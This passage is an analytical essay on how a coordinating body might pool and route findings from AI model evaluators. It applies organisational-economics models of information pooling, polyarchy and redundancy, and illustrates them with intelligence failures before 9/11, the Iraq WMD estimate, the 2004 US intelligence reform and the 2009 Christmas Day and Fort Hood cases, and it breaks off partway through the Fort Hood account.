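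The assumption about headquarters is probably too optimistic. Alonso and colleagues say their results would be similar if headquarters favoured one division, but they don't consider a headquarters with aims of its own, such as a larger budget or avoiding embarrassment. McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, argues that nobody can build a truly neutral analytical hierarchy, and that conclusions in intelligence work come from the top down. The model also fixes *λ* in advance. Kim (2025), in *The Role of Information and Inequality on Political Institutions*, models an executive who can invest in coordinating government agencies. Agencies coordinate best when they want the same policies, but the executive's ability to invest weakens the agencies' incentive to align. A new coordinating body could likewise lead evaluators to put less work into agreeing among themselves.

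### Combining weak warnings

In the model above, each manager knows a separate set of facts, but AI evaluators often examine the same system and hold partial evidence about a single fact, such as whether it has a serious fault. A body that pools their evidence may detect a danger that none of them could detect alone.

Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, use organisational economics to examine a missed danger (the attacks of 11 September 2001) and a false alarm (the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction). Pooling information can make a missed danger less likely, but it can make a false alarm more likely if several reports rest on the same evidence.

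Suppose that 1 per cent of new models have a serious fault. Three evaluators examine a new model, and each finds a warning sign that is three times as likely to appear in a faulty model as in a sound one, a likelihood ratio of 3. The initial odds of a fault are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, so one warning raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9 per cent. Each evaluator can reasonably conclude that the model is probably fine.

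If the three warnings are independent, someone who has all of them can multiply the odds that the model is faulty by 3 three times, which gives odds of 27 to 99, or a probability of about 21 per cent. "Independent" here means that, once we know whether the model is faulty, one evaluator's result doesn't help us predict another's. A developer that would delay a release at a 10 per cent risk would delay it if it had all three warnings, but not if it had only two, because two give a risk of 8.3 per cent.

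Now suppose the three warnings are copies of one signal, perhaps because two evaluators repeated what they heard from the third. The copies add no evidence, so the probability is still 2.9 per cent. An analyst who treated them as independent would estimate 21 per cent, about seven times too high. This is a correlated error, a mistake that several evaluators make together because they share a method, source or assumption. To avoid it, a body that pools findings has to know how each evaluator reached its result. Evaluators may have good reasons to withhold that information, such as keeping test questions out of training data.

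The body also needs to hear about tests that found nothing. Suppose the warning sign appears in 60 per cent of faulty models and 20 per cent of sound ones, again a ratio of 3. A clean result is then half as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one, so it halves the odds that the model is faulty. After two warnings and one clean result, the probability of a fault is about 4.3 per cent. A body that received only the warnings would calculate 8.3 per cent.

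With the same figures, all three evaluators would see the warning sign in about 22 per cent of faulty models and 0.8 per cent of sound ones. A developer with a 10 per cent threshold would catch about a fifth of the faulty models by pooling the results, and none by considering each result separately. But because faults are rare, nearly four in five of the models it delayed would be sound. Pooling is worthwhile if releasing a faulty model does much more harm than delaying a sound one.

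The calculation assumes that everyone reports honestly and that the analyst knows the likelihood ratio, which evaluators of a new kind of danger can only guess. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) traces organisational failures to people who don't want to act in the organisation's interests and people who lack the information to do so. Pooling information helps only the second group.

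### One approval or two

A coordinating body may also decide which warnings deserve attention. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of screening projects when everyone makes mistakes. In what they call a polyarchy, either of two reviewers can approve a project. In a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of both. If each reviewer independently approves a given project with probability *p*, the chance of acceptance is

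- *p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = *p*(2 − *p*) in a polyarchy, and
- *p*² in a hierarchy.

A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Here, the "project" is an alarm about an AI model. Two evaluators that can each alert a developer directly form a polyarchy. An evaluator that must first convince a coordinating body forms a hierarchy with it. If each reviewer again raises the alarm for 60 per cent of faulty models and 20 per cent of sound ones, the developer in the polyarchy receives alarms for 84 per cent of faulty models and 36 per cent of sound ones. In the hierarchy, the figures are 36 and 4 per cent.

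To choose between the two, consider what to do when the reviewers disagree. As *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) explains, a polyarchy is preferable if acting on a split decision is worthwhile on average, and a hierarchy is preferable if it isn't. Let *a* be the share of models with a fault, *x*₁ the benefit of acting on a real fault and *x*₂ the cost of acting on a false one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that a reviewer raises the alarm for a faulty and a sound model. A polyarchy is better when

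*a* *x*₁ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (1 − *a*) *x*₂ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

If 1 per cent of models are faulty, *x*₁ must be more than 66 times *x*₂. A fault that could help someone make a weapon may well meet this condition, but one that makes a model give bad restaurant advice surely doesn't. It would therefore make sense to let evaluators report the gravest dangers directly and send lesser ones through a filter.

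Committees fall between these extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, note that a committee may be wiser than any one member but takes up many people's time. If two of three reviewers with the same error rates had to agree before raising the alarm, the developer would receive warnings for about 65 per cent of faulty models and false alarms for about 10 per cent of sound ones.

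People may also judge differently once they know their place in the system. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) find that reviewers in a polyarchy, where nobody rechecks an approval, are more cautious about approving projects than the first reviewers in a hierarchy, where someone does. A central filter might therefore receive more weak warnings than evaluators now send directly to developers, and need more staff to examine them.

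This adjustment can change which arrangement is better. When reviewers keep the same standards, a worse mix of projects makes a polyarchy less attractive. But in an example where reviewers do adjust, and gains and losses are equal, Sah and Stiglitz find that the polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good. Someone who uses evaluators' current error rates to predict whether a central filter would help could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

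The same theory applies to a developer that needs one evaluator's approval to release a model. If each evaluator mistakenly approves 20 per cent of unsafe models, a developer that can try a second evaluator after a rejection will get approval for 36 per cent of them. In the 1985 model, reviewers can't tell a new project from one that another reviewer has rejected. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviewers labelled the projects they rejected, other reviewers could apply a different standard to those projects. A clearing house could reduce this shopping around by keeping a record of rejections.

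The main limitation of the basic model is its assumption that reviewers' errors are independent. If the coordinating body relies on the evaluator's summary of a test, its approval adds little protection against a mistake in the summary. The model also has no deadline. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) treats timeliness as part of what makes human decisions fallible. A second review that takes three weeks is too late if the developer plans to release its AI system in one.

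### Redundancy and how it fails

Coordinating bodies often promise to remove duplication. Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) defended duplication in government as insurance against the failure of any one agency, much as engineers include spare parts in aircraft. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) developed the argument formally. The value of this deliberate overlap, called redundancy, depends on whether the overlapping parts fail independently.

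Suppose three tests each catch a certain fault half the time. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent, so together they catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. If they are identical, they all catch it or all miss it, so together they catch it only 50 per cent of the time. Real tests will usually fall in between. If they behave identically in half of cases and independently in the rest, they catch it about 69 per cent of the time.

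A body that sets standards can improve each evaluator's testing and still reduce the share of faults the group catches. Three independent tests that each catch half of all faults will together catch 87.5 per cent. If the body finds a test that catches 60 per cent and tells all three evaluators to use it instead of their own, the group will catch only 60 per cent. The evaluators may not notice the loss, because their results will agree more often and agreement looks like confirmation. However, varied tests produce more false alarms, so someone has to sort through the results.

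These calculations assume that evaluators work equally hard however many of them there are. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work for taking agencies' behaviour as given. In his model, a political leader chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. The agencies may disagree with the leader's aims or face a collective action problem, in which each benefits if the task is done but would rather leave the work to the others.

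The volunteer's dilemma, a simple game, shows how this free-riding can make redundancy counterproductive. Suppose that a perfect test takes an evaluator 1 unit of effort, and that every evaluator gains 4 units if anyone runs it. An evaluator working alone will always run the test, but when there are several, each may hope that another will do it.

If the evaluators all follow the same strategy and can't communicate, each skips the test with a probability *q* that makes running it and skipping it equally attractive. For *n* evaluators, 4*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 1. With two evaluators, *q* is one quarter, so the chance that nobody runs the test is about 6 per cent. With three, *q* is one half and the chance rises to 12.5 per cent, and it approaches 25 per cent as more evaluators join.

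A coordinating body could solve this problem with little effort by naming who must run the test and checking that they did. It wouldn't need to know more about AI than the evaluators do. The problem would also be smaller if evaluators gained something from running the test themselves, such as a fee or a publication. Competition between evaluators can therefore preserve redundant testing, even though it discourages sharing.

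Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, describes other ways extra protection can backfire, using guards at nuclear sites as his example. An additional guard may be an insider who helps a thief. Guards may also be less careful because others are on duty, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks. A developer that knows five evaluators will check its model might similarly put less work into its own tests.

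AI evaluation carries a risk much like the one from insiders, because every evaluator with access to a hazardous finding could leak it. Suppose that each evaluator has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the finding and a 50 per cent chance of catching a given fault. Adding a fifth evaluator raises the chance of catching the fault by about 3 percentage points and the chance of a leak by nearly 2. Each further evaluator adds half as much detection as the one before, but almost the same risk of a leak. Beyond some number, adding an evaluator does more harm than good, and that number is lower if a leak would be very damaging.

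Redundancy also burdens the organisation being evaluated. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that redundancy was associated with higher compliance costs for the contractors. An AI developer that has to answer the same questions from several evaluators would face a similar burden. A coordinating body could reduce it by collecting routine documents once, while leaving each evaluator to design its own tests.

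### Conditions that favour a coordinating body

Pooling and redundancy can work against each other. Evaluators who compare notes during their tests may notice a danger sooner, but they may also talk each other into the same view, which makes their results less independent. A coordinating body can get much of the benefit of both by having each evaluator submit its result before seeing anyone else's. The body can then pool results that are still fairly independent, and the evaluators can compare methods afterwards to work out why they disagreed. An urgent danger would have to be an exception, because waiting for the last evaluator could take too long.

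A body that sets standards would do best to standardise reports rather than tests. A common form that records the method, the source of the evidence and any tests that found no problem would let an analyst judge whether three warnings are independent. Evaluators could then use different tests, and analysts could still combine the findings. Some overlap in the tests is still useful, because two evaluators who run the same test can catch mistakes in how either of them ran it.

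Assigning evaluators makes the most sense when several of them could examine the same danger and each expects someone else to do it. The coordinating body should choose evaluators with different methods, because repeating similar tests adds little information. Assignment is less useful where evaluators already compete to find faults.

The case for a body that directs evaluators requires the most assumptions. The organisations under it must be strongly biased towards their own interests, and inconsistent decisions must be very harmful. Rival developers deciding whether to delay a dangerous release may meet both conditions, since a delay by one company achieves little if another releases a similar model the next day. The body must also pursue the common interest. Alonso and colleagues assume that the headquarters in their model does so, but McKee doubts that this is possible.

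## The intelligence reform of 2004 and the failures that prompted it

In December 2004 the US Congress created the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to oversee fifteen intelligence agencies and parts of agencies. It acted within five months of the report of the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. A separate commission was still investigating why the same agencies had wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Garicano and Posner's model distinguishes missed dangers, such as the attacks, from false alarms, such as the Iraq assessment. The reform was designed mainly to prevent missed dangers.

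### Two men the CIA knew about

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were two of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 and crashed it into the Pentagon. The CIA had known about Mihdhar for twenty months, but the FBI, which was responsible for finding terrorists inside the United States, began looking for the two men only in late August 2001. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, lists ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, most of them involving Mihdhar and Hazmi.

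In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, analysed messages associated with men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. They were Mihdhar, Hazmi and Salem al Hazmi, the subjects of the Commission staff's *Three 9/11 Hijackers*. The NSA's own database held enough information to work out Nawaf's full name, and the State Department could then have found that he had a US visa, issued in Jeddah at almost the same time as Mihdhar's. But the NSA saw its job as answering requests from other agencies, and the Commission found that it "waited to be asked".

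In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting of al Qaeda operatives in Kuala Lumpur and also learned that he had a US visa. On 5 January an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit drafted a message to the FBI about this. The agent needed permission from the unit's deputy chief to send it and never got it, according to CBS News. Everyone involved later said they remembered nothing about the message, so it is unclear whether someone misjudged its importance or overlooked it. Either way, because the CIA required approval, one person's inaction was enough to stop the message. The CIA also failed to put Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist.

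*Two September 11 Hijackers*, a report by the Justice Department's inspector general, describes how little the FBI gained from having five of its own employees in the Bin Laden unit during this period. One tried to read every incoming cable, but there were too many for one person. His post was vacant from January to July 2000, and his successor did not think that reading all the cables was his job. Another agent, who had received no instructions about his duties, chose which cables to open mostly by their subject lines. Evaluators embedded at AI companies could have the same trouble if nobody tells them what to look for, or if they need the company's permission to report what they find.

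Mihdhar and his companions flew on to Bangkok before officials there received a warning, and the CIA lost track of them. On 15 January he and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles. A cable about Hazmi's flight reached the CIA in early March. Several people in the Bin Laden unit opened it but misjudged its importance, and nobody had taken over the case from the officer who had handled it before moving on to other work. The two men later lived in San Diego with an FBI informant, but the FBI did not realize how close it was to them.

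In October 2000 al Qaeda bombed the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer, and killed seventeen sailors. A source shared by the FBI and CIA knew one of the organisers, Khallad. In January 2001 the source picked Khallad out of a photograph from Kuala Lumpur, which connected Mihdhar to the bombing. The FBI agent working with the source didn't speak any of his languages, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate because their time with the source was short. The CIA recorded the identification only in internal reports that the FBI could not read. In *The System Was Blinking Red*, its chapter on the months before the attacks, the 9/11 Commission presents this as a failure to share information despite goodwill on both sides. The main causes were the language barrier and the CIA's habit of keeping its fuller reports to itself.

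In May 2001, a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", reread the old cables and learned of Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up" but did not tell his FBI counterpart, because he was thinking about Malaysia rather than the United States. Better technology would hardly have prevented this misjudgement, since John already worked alongside the people who needed to know.

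On 11 June an FBI analyst, "Jane", and a CIA analyst, "Dave", met FBI agents in New York who were investigating the *Cole* bombing. Jane showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. She had also found NSA reports about the meeting there, but a legal restriction marked on them barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office. Her database search had missed the visa because the CIA had never distributed its reports on Mihdhar. Dave knew about the visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him what he knew. He believed he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information, though this was a matter of habit rather than law. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

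John also asked "Mary", an FBI analyst working at the CIA, to go through the material in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood what it meant. Both men were on the watchlist three days later. Jane asked the FBI's New York office to search for Mihdhar, but she labelled the request "Routine", which gave the office thirty days to respond. When one of the *Cole* investigators wanted to help, she told him he could not because of "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. The Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules and that he could have searched under the existing *Cole* case. The search went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and who was still looking for Mihdhar on 11 September.

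The law therefore blocked less information sharing than officials believed, and the computers could only find what agencies had entered. Habit and misjudgement caused most of the failures. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that some of the problems were within the FBI, which lacked an effective analytical programme.

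It is harder to know whether earlier sharing would have prevented the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought watchlisting alone would probably not have stopped them, since al Qaeda had replaced other operatives who failed to enter the country and neither man was one of the pilots. But it thought the FBI could have detained both men in August 2001, for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that this might have derailed the plot. The men were using their real names, although investigators would still have needed luck to find them in time.

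### From "need to know" to "need to share"

Under the "need to know" principle, officials can see secret information only after showing that they need it. In *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission objects that this assumes people can tell in advance who will need the information. The New York agents could not ask about the visa because they did not know it existed. The Commission also observes that officials could be prosecuted or disciplined for sharing too much, but not for sharing too little.

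*The 9/11 Commission Report* recommended a "need to share" culture in which officials would have a duty to make information available. Agencies would write reports that separated the facts from how they had been obtained, so that more people could read the facts. Each agency would keep its own database, but analysts elsewhere could search it, and the network would record who had looked at what.

The Commission did not think sharing was enough. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make sure they work as a team. In the Hazmi and Mihdhar case, nobody had the job of gathering what the agencies knew, assigning tasks and checking whether anyone had done them. This fits what happened to the March cable, which people received and opened but did not act on.

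The agencies had shared information much more freely in December 1999, when officials feared attacks around the millennium. The FBI, which at other times shared almost nothing, passed on a great deal, and some of the intelligence agencies' information even reached local police and airport managers. This happened under the same laws and organisation charts as before, so these did not make sharing impossible. But the CIA lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi in the first weeks of January 2000, as this period ended. The head of the al Qaeda unit acknowledged that his overworked staff may have let up after the alert. A few weeks of freer sharing therefore didn't guarantee that someone would follow up a particular lead.

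### The Iraq weapons estimate

President George W. Bush set up the WMD Commission in February 2004, chaired by Judge Laurence Silberman and former Senator Charles Robb, according to the Arms Control Association. In March 2005, the commission reported that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed poor collection of information, serious errors in analysis and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions.

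Agencies disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. AlterNet's *We Told You So* (2005) points out that press reports before the invasion had described a split among analysts. The main official estimate, from October 2002, also recorded the dissent. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research considered the evidence too weak to show that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, as they turned out to be. Experts at the Energy Department agreed about the tubes, but thought on other grounds that Iraq was probably rebuilding the programme.

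The bureau was not right about everything, since it did not dissent from the estimate's main claims about chemical and biological weapons. But anyone who read the estimate could see the bureau's objection, so the agencies could learn about it without a new channel. They needed to examine why a small office with access to much of the same evidence had reached a different conclusion.

The estimate's claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons rested almost entirely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the factories up. American analysts received about a hundred reports of his stories, but the errors in them were correlated because every report depended on his honesty. Poor information sharing also contributed. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that another source was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his earlier report, and the estimate used it.

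The two inquiries therefore support different remedies. Before the 2001 attacks, wider access to the CIA's cables would have given the FBI a better chance of finding Mihdhar, but circulating Curveball's claims more widely would mostly have persuaded more people to believe them. In the second case, analysts needed to know how many sources lay behind the reports, and someone senior had to be willing to test the majority's assumptions.

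The commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence, so its account covers only part of what went wrong (The Vindicator, *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*). It also recommended letting the new DNI settle disputes between agencies on his own authority (RFE/RL, 2005). This could help when agencies disagree about who may see a file, but it would be riskier when they disagree about evidence. In 2002 the official who coordinated the agencies also ran the CIA, and a ruling from him on the tubes would probably have favoured the CIA's mistaken view.

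### What Congress created

Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on 17 December 2004. Until then, the Director of Central Intelligence had run the CIA, coordinated the other agencies and served as the President's main intelligence adviser. The 9/11 Commission thought that no recent director had done all three jobs effectively. It also found that the director was responsible for the performance of agencies whose budgets he did not control and whose leaders he could not dismiss. In 1998 the director, George Tenet, declared in a memorandum that "we are at war" with al Qaeda, but the memorandum had little effect. The head of the NSA believed that it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

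Congress made the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) the head of the intelligence community and had a separate official run the CIA. It gave the DNI more power than the former Director of Central Intelligence, who had held both jobs, but less than the 9/11 Commission wanted.

| Power | The Commission's proposal | The 2004 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the budget | Submit one budget for national intelligence | The DNI determines this budget |
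| Receiving the money | Congress pays the director, who distributes it | Most of the money still goes through the Defense Department, though the DNI directs how it is allotted |
| Moving money | Shift funds between agencies as priorities change | The DNI needs White House budget approval, and can take only limited sums without the department head's consent |
| Moving staff | Set personnel policy and ease transfers between agencies | The DNI can move staff for up to two years, under procedures agreed with department heads |
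| Choosing agency heads | Approve nominees for all the main agencies | The DNI can block nominees for the NSA and the two satellite agencies, but is only consulted about the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Military intelligence | Leave it with the Defense Department | The same |

The DNI could move little money without the department head's consent. The amount taken from a department or agency in a year could not exceed $150 million and had to be less than 5 per cent of its national intelligence funds. From an agency with a budget of $10 billion, the DNI could therefore move at most 1.5 per cent.

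The Defense Department had the most to lose from a stronger DNI, because it housed the NSA and the agencies that build spy satellites and interpret their images. Its allies in Congress, led by Duncan Hunter, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, feared that a powerful DNI might come between military commanders and the intelligence they needed in battle. To win their votes, Congress added a clause protecting the legal responsibilities of department heads. A secretary of defense who disliked one of the DNI's decisions could argue that it violated this clause. The DNI therefore nominally directed other agencies but often had to bargain with them, as a coordinating body does.

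The Act also gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which Bush had established by executive order a few months earlier. The NCTC was to bring together what all the agencies knew about international terrorism. It could also plan operations and assign roles to agencies, but it could not direct how the agencies carried out those operations. Its head reported to the DNI about intelligence and to the President about planning. Congress left out the 9/11 Commission's proposal to give the head a say in choosing the counterterrorism chiefs at the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. The Commission had proposed this so that the centre would not have "great nominal authority and little real power".

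If the NCTC had existed in January 2000, it could have assigned one team to follow Mihdhar and told the FBI to watch for him. But it would have needed the CIA's cables, and it could still have misjudged them.

The Act created the Information Sharing Environment, a set of common rules and linked systems for sharing terrorism information beyond the intelligence agencies. It was meant to connect federal agencies with state and local governments and with companies. Its programme manager could issue standards but did not command the organisations that had to adopt them.

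In January 2009 the DNI, Mike McConnell, went further by issuing Intelligence Community Directive 501, which required agencies to make the intelligence they collected and the analysis they produced "discoverable", with some exemptions. An analyst who searched for a subject would learn that a relevant report existed, even without permission to open it, and could request access. An agency that refused had to justify its decision, and the DNI could settle any dispute.

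This would have helped Jane, because her search would have shown that the CIA had information on Mihdhar, but it would have made no difference to John, who had already read the cables. The *Cole* investigators in New York might not have qualified, because the directive covered the intelligence community, which includes only part of the FBI.

A clearing house for AI findings could likewise warn a developer of a reported flaw in models like its own without revealing how to exploit it. But someone would still have to decide who receives the details, and rival companies have no equivalent of the DNI to do so.

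### Posner's case against the reform

Richard Posner, the federal appeals judge who wrote the economic model of intelligence failures with Garicano, was one of the reform's best-known critics. In a review of the Commission's report for The New York Times in August 2004, and in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he argued that the Commission's remedy did not follow from its evidence. He thought surprise attacks succeed mainly because there are too many possible attacks to guard against, and that the clues look obvious only afterwards. He also argued that a central director would slow the flow of intelligence to the President and reduce the variety of views he received. Posner objected to the speed of the reform as well, which Congress debated during an election campaign.

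The record partly supports his point about hindsight. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that there were tens of thousands of warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorists, and probably more. But three weeks before the attacks, Mary saw the significance of Hazmi's flight without knowing what was coming. Hindsight may make the whole plot seem easier to discover than it was, but it does not explain why nobody told the FBI about the visa in 2000.

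Posner is more convincing when he doubts that a single person in charge would have made the difference. On 23 August 2001, Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". It concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom immigration officers had arrested in Minnesota because an FBI agent suspected he planned to hijack a plane. The 9/11 Commission reports that Tenet saw this as an FBI case and did not discuss it with anyone at the White House or the FBI. The acting head of the FBI did not learn of the arrest until 11 September. Tenet was already the official at the top of the system, and his lack of power over budgets did not prevent him from passing the information on.

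The dissent on Iraq also fits Posner's argument for variety. The bureau that doubted the nuclear claims worked for the Secretary of State, not the head of the CIA, so it had little reason to defer to the CIA's analysts. The Act left the bureau under the Secretary. Congress also told the DNI to have people challenge the agencies' conclusions with alternative analysis, which suggests Congress took the danger of uniform thinking seriously. But variety alone did not prevent the mistake, because most readers of the estimate went along with the majority.

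Posner preferred a DNI who coordinated the agencies rather than managing them, and he wanted a domestic intelligence service separate from the FBI, like Britain's MI5. The FBI's record before the attacks supports his low opinion of its intelligence work. But a new service would have created another boundary for information to cross, and much of it had been lost at such boundaries.

### Zegart's account of failed adaptation

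*Spying Blind* (2007), by the political scientist Amy Zegart, examines why the intelligence agencies changed so little in the decade before the September 11 attacks. Zegart counted 340 recommendations for improving the agencies in twelve studies published between the end of the Cold War and the attacks. The government fully carried out 35 of them and took no action on 268.

She gave three reasons. Agencies have habits and internal cultures that resist change. Presidents and members of Congress gain few votes from intelligence reform and make powerful enemies if they attempt it. Finally, American government divides authority among so many committees and departments that opponents have many chances to block a reform.

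The 9/11 Commission's findings largely agree with her. A 1992 study recommended strengthening the system for warning of surprise attacks, but the measures made little progress under later directors. In 1996 Congress created new posts to help the Director of Central Intelligence manage the other agencies, but gave those posts only limited authority. The habits that kept information about Mihdhar from being shared had made some sense during the Cold War, when agencies mostly watched slow-moving military targets and exchanging finished reports was enough.

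Her count does not show that all 340 recommendations were good. Some may have deserved to fail, and others would have done nothing to stop al Qaeda. The millennium alert is also a problem for her theory, because the agencies changed their behaviour within weeks when they were frightened enough. She could reply that they soon changed back, as one would expect if fear had changed their behaviour but not their routines. Her theory is less useful for explaining the errors over Iraq, where analysts relied on bad sources and did not question their own assumptions.

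Zegart's account helps explain the compromises in the 2004 Act. Even after nearly 3,000 deaths, the Defense Department's allies had enough influence to limit the DNI's control over its agencies. Zegart and Posner both had reason to expect the reform to disappoint, but they disagreed about why. On Posner's view, the new layer would delay warnings and discourage dissent, and strengthening it would make matters worse, whereas on Zegart's, it was too weak to change how the agencies worked. Later failures could help decide between them, since information getting stuck in the new offices would support Posner and information never leaving the old agencies would support Zegart.

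## What inquiries found after the reform

Two attacks tested the new system within seven weeks of each other in late 2009, and a third did in 2013. The inquiries that followed describe four ways a warning can be missed. An agency may fail to send what it knows. Others may fail to search for information they could access, or may read it without understanding it. People may also see that something needs doing but assume that someone else is responsible. A sharing body mainly addresses the failure to send, so how much it could help depends on how often the other three are the cause.

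### The Christmas Day bomb attempt

On 25 December 2009, a 23-year-old Nigerian called Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended into Detroit. The bomb caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, had organised the plot.

On 18 November, Abdulmutallab's father had told officers at the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son was under the influence of extremists and planned to travel to Yemen. The embassy therefore knew his name but didn't know about a plot. Other agencies had reports about the Yemeni group's plans and about a partly identified man who was probably Abdulmutallab. The Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) describes analysts interested in an unnamed Nigerian with ties to Anwar al-Aulaqi, an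 American preacher living in Yemen, but nobody matched this man to the name from the embassy.

Analysts at the CIA and the NCTC, the centre meant to bring all terrorism intelligence together, could search the relevant reports. The NCTC also kept a database of suspected terrorists, which an FBI-led office used to draw up the watchlists. The White House (2010) concluded that a lack of information sharing did not appear to have contributed to the failure. According to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010), the two former chairs of the 9/11 Commission agreed and blamed poor analysis.

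The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure, some of which concern information sharing. The CIA did not circulate one key report until after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports already in the FBI's systems because her computer profile had an error. Committee members Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr disputed the DNI's claim that this was not a failure to share. The two accounts are compatible because CIA and NCTC analysts had enough information to identify Abdulmutallab, but the committee thought that officers elsewhere might also have made the connection if the CIA had sent its report.

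One CIA office ran only a limited search on Abdulmutallab's name and missed the key reports. The NCTC's watchlisting staff normally processed whatever other agencies sent them and did no research of their own. At the State Department, someone left a letter out of Abdulmutallab's name, so the computer did not show his valid US visa. A search that allowed for spelling mistakes would probably have found it.

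Analysts also focused on possible attacks on Americans in Yemen, and paid less attention to the possibility that the same group would attack the United States. The overlap between the CIA and the NCTC, which the White House called "intentional redundancy", should have provided a second chance to notice the plot. But analysts at both agencies had the same reports and the same priorities, so they made the same mistake.

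The overlap also blurred responsibility. The NCTC told the Senate committee that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for connecting the evidence. Its daily threat report followed only the most serious threats, and Chambliss and Burr found that no single office there examined the rest. The Intelligence Community Review Panel, made up of four current and former officials appointed by the DNI, found a similar problem in watchlisting. People at each step assumed that someone else had done the thorough check, which resembles the volunteer's dilemma.

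The inquiries disagreed about how much to change. The White House saw no need to reorganise the agencies, but wanted a process for tracking each serious threat and holding departments accountable for following up. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the NCTC poorly organised for its work and short of analysts. It recommended that the CIA circulate urgent reports within two days, and that the NCTC accept watchlist nominations based on incomplete identities. It also wanted more analysts to have access to the CIA's operational messages. The Intelligence Community Review Panel wanted analysts to use the NCTC's database to build files on suspects from fragments of information, instead of treating it as a store of completed nominations.

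Even good analysis might not have kept Abdulmutallab off the plane. The panel thought there was enough intelligence to nominate him for the No Fly list, but was less sure that officials would have approved the nomination under the criteria at the time.

### The Fort Hood shooting

On 5 November 2009, Major Nidal Malik Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, a military base in Texas. Almost a year earlier, he had begun writing to Aulaqi, a preacher the FBI was investigating. Two of the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces handled the messages. These task forces combine FBI agents with officers on loan from other agencies, including the Defense Department, partly so that each agency can use the others' records.

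The FBI asked its former director William Webster to investigate. The Webster Commission found that the San Diego task force had read Hasan's first message, which asked whether a Muslim soldier who attacked fellow soldiers would be a martyr. San Diego identified a Nidal Malik Hasan at Walter Reed, an army hospital in Washington, and on 7 January 2009 it asked the Washington task force to look into him. San Diego later read fourteen more messages from Hasan and two replies from Aulaqi, but did not connect them with the request it had sent to Washington.

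The volume of material helps explain this. By mid-June, one agent and one analyst had reviewed more than 20,000 documents in the Aulaqi case, and the eighteen messages between Aulaqi and Hasan made up fewer than one in a thousand of them. The computer system could not link a new message to an earlier one. The analyst kept track of people in a spreadsheet but had not added Hasan to it.

The Army had other information about Hasan. Lieberman and Collins (2011) report in *A Ticking Time Bomb*, written for the Senate's homeland security committee, that an instructor and a colleague each compared him to a ticking bomb during his medical training. But his official evaluations described his interest in violent extremism as valuable research.

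In Washington, a supervisor took seven weeks to assign San Diego's request to an officer on loan from the Defense Department's criminal investigators. The officer first read it ninety days after receiving it, on the day the work was due, and finished the assessment in four hours. He saw the favourable evaluations but had no access to local files, which showed that Hasan ranked in the bottom quarter of his training programme and had been on probation. He did not search the database that contained the other messages because he did not know it existed. He concluded that Hasan was writing to Aulaqi for research and decided not to interview him, partly to avoid harming Hasan's career.

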